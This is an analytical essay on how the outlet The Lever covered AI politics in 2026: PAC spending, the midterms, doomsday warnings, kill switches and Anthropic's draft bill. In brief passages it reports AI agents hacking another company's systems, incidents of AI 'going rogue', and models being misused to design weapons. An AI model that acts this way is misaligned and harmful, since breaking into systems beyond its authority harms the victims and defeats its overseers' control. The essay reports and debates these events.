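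The term "Big Tech" is good enough for a story about companies trying to influence their regulators, but not for one about what those companies want, because the two networks disagree on whether states should be free to regulate AI in the meantime.

The Lever examined Leading the Future more closely than its rival. In August it worked with The American Prospect on *Vets for AI* (Goldstein, 2026), about Max Rose, a former Democratic congressman from Staten Island. Rose appeared on cable news as a voice for VoteVets, a veterans' group that had spent millions on moderate Democrats in primaries. He was also an adviser to Leading the Future. The New York Times had reported that job in May, and Goldstein added that Rose never disclosed it in his television appearances or in the opinion articles where he defended Silicon Valley. The finding is useful without a theory of motive, because viewers would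 want to know who else employs the person advising them.

The Lever's coverage of Public First Action was thinner. The commission story concerns politicians whom that network supported, but The American Prospect had traced the ads for Foushee and Gottheimer six months earlier. By the time of Sirota's April interview, the press had also reported that an Anthropic-funded PAC was opposing Leading the Future in Bores's race. The episode's summary mentions only the super PACs against him. A story about a lone legislator facing a rich industry obviously suits a populist outlet, and the rich backers on his side complicate it.

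### The November results

Democrats won the midterms by a huge margin. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, that the party might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Hashim thought that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's PACs had failed while "safety PACs won big".

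The first half of that verdict on the PACs is well supported. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

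The "won big" claim is more doubtful. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. In an election this lopsided, a candidate's party probably mattered far more than which AI donors supported them, so the results are a poor measure of the effect of either side's money.

Win rates are a poor measure too. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI networks. Fairshake's candidates won about 92% of the races it entered. They won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates. The AI networks also avoided close contests in the fall. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct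 spending had gone to contested general election races.

Money spent on a safe seat may buy goodwill from someone who is certain to be in Congress the following January, even though it won't change who wins. As of June, Leading the Future's three biggest beneficiaries were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams. They included Ritchie Torres of New York, for whom it had spent more than $982,000 on ads. Goldstein's commission story is about this kind of influence, and it became more relevant after the November election because its subjects will belong to the majority and have a real chance to turn their framework into law.

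Hashim expects the opposite effect to be stronger. Members of Congress should be less afraid of Leading the Future now that they have seen it lose, and he predicts a tougher AI bill in the first few months of 2027. But the loss in South Carolina weakens only the influence the group has through fear, not through gratitude. Comparing the commission's framework with what its members supported in December 2025, before the ads ran, would test the money's effect better than counting seats.

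## September 2026: The Lever's case that doomsday warnings serve the AI companies

AI catastrophe became front-page news two months before the midterms, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives." *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post had 159 million views by September 10. Many people were already nervous because AI agents made by OpenAI had hacked into another company's systems in July. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes voters at a New Jersey coffee morning on September 12 asking their member of Congress about machines taking over the world. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of powerful models.

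### Stoller's essay and the editors' note

The Lever's main response was an essay by Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly power and publishes the newsletter BIG. Stoller posted it there on September 11. The Lever then republished it with the words "AI doomsday distraction" in the URL, and ScheerPost reprinted The Lever's version.

In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) begins by accusing executives at the top AI companies of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" over the previous month. He cites Coxon's post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that most of the company's staff agreed with Coxon, and he put the odds of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10 percent.

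Stoller places the people who give such warnings in the network that once surrounded Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire. He calls its members, the effective altruists, "a quasi-religious order" who believe that hyper-rational elites can guide humanity. Effective altruists would say that they use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Stoller concedes that the technology is improving and that "some dangerous events have happened recently."

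Stoller expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public within six weeks at a value of "multiple trillions", which would make many of the people who say AI might end the world millionaires or billionaires. OpenAI might follow. He doubted that either company had a sustainable business. They had raised hundreds of billions of dollars, were probably still unprofitable, and were competing with each other and with cheaper Chinese models.

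These details suggest a motive. A company planning a share sale has good reason to persuade investors that its product will change the world, and one facing cheap competitors has good reason to want rules that only large firms can meet. The Lever concludes, in the line under its headline, that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it.

Stoller's forecast was somewhat off. Anthropic went public on November 19, ten weeks after the essay, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Baker (2026) in *Welcome to Anthropic's IPO*. But In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* called it the largest initial public offering ever, so Stoller was right that some of the people giving the warnings were about to get very rich. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that going public then would be "ill-advised", and the company put off its sale until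 2027, according to National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* (2026). The delay doesn't fit well with the idea that the panic was engineered to sell shares, though Altman may have had other reasons to wait.

The Lever's editors added a note above the essay. They acknowledged Amodei's call for a slowdown and Altman's remark, both made after Stoller wrote, but maintained that the companies were "still asking to set the rules." They wrote that the real crisis was "our failure to govern the powerful people" who build AI and profit from it, rather than the technology itself.

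Stoller is an outside writer giving an opinion, so The Lever isn't responsible for every phrase in his essay. The editors' note gives the outlet's own view and is bolder than the essay. Stoller grants that dangerous things have happened, whereas the editors barely allow that the technology itself could be dangerous.

Stoller soon wrote a second essay for BIG, which Belshaw (2026) quotes at length in *Big Tech & AI*. In it, Stoller argues that the government already has laws it could use against AI companies and chooses not to enforce them. He cites unsealed documents from the New York Times copyright case, in which, by his account, OpenAI admitted getting around paywalls to collect articles. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, heard about this, he replied "ah nice." Stoller says he wouldn't oppose new rules but thinks they are beside the point while powerful people can ignore the old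 ones. He also concedes that some panic may be necessary to spur action, though he had just accused executives of engineering one.

### The kill switch that Newsom vetoed

On September 12 Sirota promoted a companion story in The Lever, *Newsom Killed The AI Kill Switch*, about California's SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), it would have made technology companies liable for harms their AI models caused and required a "kill switch" for systems that people misused or that went rogue.

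Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk as thezvi, didn't believe this was Newsom's real reason, since Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Mowshowitz thought the real reasons were worry about the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. The Lever hints at those ambitions by calling Newsom a "2028 hopeful".

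In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) reported plenty of lobbying over the bill, but the governor could have vetoed it without anyone buying the decision. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi argued that it would "kill California tech", according to KQED, and critics expected it to discourage developers from sharing open-source software.

The story seems to contradict the editors' note, since a law requiring kill switches makes sense only if AI systems can themselves become dangerous. Sirota (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two in the Substack post promoting the story. He argues that AI can be regulated, and credits Stoller with the point that liability laws have limited other risks. For Sirota, the "real" existential risk is corruption, because it may prevent the government from doing the simple things needed to keep AI under control. On this view,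 AI could get out of control, and the companies' political power makes that more likely. This view resembles the plot of *Don't Look Up*, in which the comet is real and a technology billionaire's plan to mine it helps to doom everyone.

Sirota's position is coherent, and more persuasive than calling catastrophe a distraction. But it doesn't fit well with Stoller's portrait of the safety movement, which he compares to a religious order. One group in that movement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, campaigns on catastrophic risk and was a sponsor of SB 1047, the bill whose veto The Lever regrets.

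The September alarm also led to an order that The Lever had reason to welcome. On September 18, Newsom told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) attributes this to alarm over incidents of AI going rogue. The order asked experts to consider a kill switch alongside independent audits but did not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

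Such a switch may not be technically feasible, as Kay (2026) reported in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*. A company can stop a model that runs on its own servers, for example, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Newsom still promoted a kill switch for halting dangerous releases in November, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

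The Lever's story came out about a week before Newsom's order, but the national alarm is more likely to have caused it. Talk of doomsday probably pushed Newsom back toward a rule he had rejected, which is some evidence against the argument that such talk distracts politicians from governing AI companies.

### Does the motive discredit the warning?

Stoller's evidence about money shows that AI companies could gain from the alarm, but it doesn't establish whether the alarm is justified. It makes sense to ask people who have no financial stake in the answer.

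There are such people in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, works at a university in Montreal and gives similar warnings. In the week of Coxon's post, Bernie Sanders, Sirota's former boss, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The industry would have little reason to want such a ban.

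Coxon doesn't look much like part of a corporate campaign either. He accused both companies by name. He left Anthropic about ten weeks before its share sale, and he had been there only four months, according to Bode (2026) in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. He also didn't ask for rules that the companies could write. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he hadn't said what anyone should do.

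Hubinger did stand to gain, since he still worked at Anthropic. Stoller introduces him as "another 20-something" employee and leaves out his research. Hubinger was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how AI systems might come to pursue goals their developers never intended. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so his concern predates any financial interest he had in the company.

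None of this proves the warnings right, since people can sincerely hold a mistaken belief for years. The people who fear AI most may also be the most likely to take jobs at a company that talks about safety, so widespread agreement inside Anthropic with the warnings is weak evidence that they are true.

Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, gives a reasonable version of the safety side's reply. He accepts that people can fairly accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture (an industry gaining control of the rules or the regulator meant to restrain it), but he still thinks the warnings deserve to be taken seriously.

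Other critics interpreted the events of September much as Stoller did. Bode argued that the press's obsession with doomsday hid a deadlier problem, the collapse of the agencies that regulate companies in the public interest. Barrett called the executives' talk a misdirection play, because they sound like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. His complaint is hard to dismiss, since an executive who thinks a product might kill everyone can stop building it, or at least owes the public a good explanation. AI companies usually answer that less careful competitors would build it instead, which may be true but also serves their interests.

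### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence for The Lever's conclusion appeared a month after the essay. In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required licenses for the evaluators who test models, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

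So Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, had drafted fairly gentle rules for itself and included a form of federal preemption. It also helps fund Public First Action, which has fought attempts to override state laws, so the draft makes Anthropic's commitment to those laws look conditional.

OpenAI's record also helps The Lever's case. Altman asked Congress in 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill guarded support. Brockman later helped fund Leading the Future. When a company's leaders ask for regulation in general and then fight a particular bill, it is fair to suspect they want to choose the rules themselves.

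However, safety advocates were among those who attacked Anthropic's draft. If their movement were just cover for the companies, they should have welcomed it. Stoller is right that AI companies shouldn't write the rules, but he overlooks how many people in the safety movement agree with him.

Sirota's conclusion doesn't depend on warnings of catastrophe being a distraction. If AI might kill a great many people, it matters even more that its makers don't write their own rules. That possibility also affects which rules to choose. Sirota favors liability laws, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* takes up a similar idea. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm, and the company can't pay more than it owns. That may deter a company from selling a defective chatbot. But liability is a poor remedy for a disaster that would bankrupt the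 company many times over or leave nobody to sue, so anyone worried about such a disaster will also want outside testing before release.

### The same charge from the free-market side

Opponents of regulation also accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. They argue that large firms can benefit from strict rules because they can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than a start-up can. Marc Andreessen applied this argument to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, comparing executives who ask for AI rules to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Two years later he helped launch Leading the Future.

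David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, made the same charge against a plan that Amodei published in November 2026. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) describes Anthropic's share sale as the culmination of a years-long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules. The column differs from Stoller's essay in its politics but is otherwise similar, and both use a religious insult.

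The Lever is therefore making the same charge as investors whose political spending it has investigated for a year. The charge could still be right, but people who make it disagree about what the government should do. Andreessen concludes that it should regulate AI less, while Stoller wants it to prosecute more.

The charge is also too easy to make, because almost any rule is either strict enough to keep out small competitors or weak enough to let large companies do as they like. To judge a bill, one has to consider what it would require, who would enforce it and who could afford to comply. Anthropic's October draft looks self-serving by that standard. Amodei's November plan looks less so, since it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, though smaller developers might find its other requirements harder to afford.

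### What the slant finds and what it misses

The Lever's populism makes its reporters good at finding undisclosed interests. Reporters who assume that a company is paying for influence will look through incorporation papers and gift disclosures that others ignore. The Lever's stories on the Searchlight Institute and Google's Chicago summit came from such records. But the focus on corporations that CJR noted also limits its reporting.

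The Lever examines the technology less closely. In September there was evidence of danger that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. OpenAI's agents had carried out the July hack, and Anthropic had published a report on criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens, according to Barrett. Stoller's opening gives dangerous events half a sentence. Readers trying to decide whether executives had engineered the panic would want to know what the agents did, whether anyone had told them to do it and who had checked.

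The slant also leads The Lever to neglect safety groups' reasons. Stoller describes their social circle, ages and coming wealth. One of their main arguments is that developers can't yet reliably predict or control what a very capable model will do. Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on that engineering claim.

The Lever probably gives the least attention to the benefits of AI. In the story about Google's summit, they are the subject of sessions for legislators on a free trip. That is reasonable in a story about lobbying, but someone who read only such stories would have little idea why so many people use AI or what they might lose under a badly written rule.

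The Lever's slant is clearest in its commentary and headlines. Its reporters often hedge, as Goldstein did with "seems intended", but the commentary describes executives who "engineered" a panic and "oligarchs" with politicians "they own". Those words assert intent or control, which lobbying reports and donation records can't establish.

The Lever could also hold this suspicion almost regardless of what the companies do. Sirota complained in 2023 that the risks were being neglected and later that they were talked about too much, though he could fairly answer that he objected to the companies' power both times. The Lever would still help readers by explaining what would count in an AI company's favor. A good test would be whether a company backs a bill like SB 1047 without asking for changes, which The Lever's reporters could check in public records.
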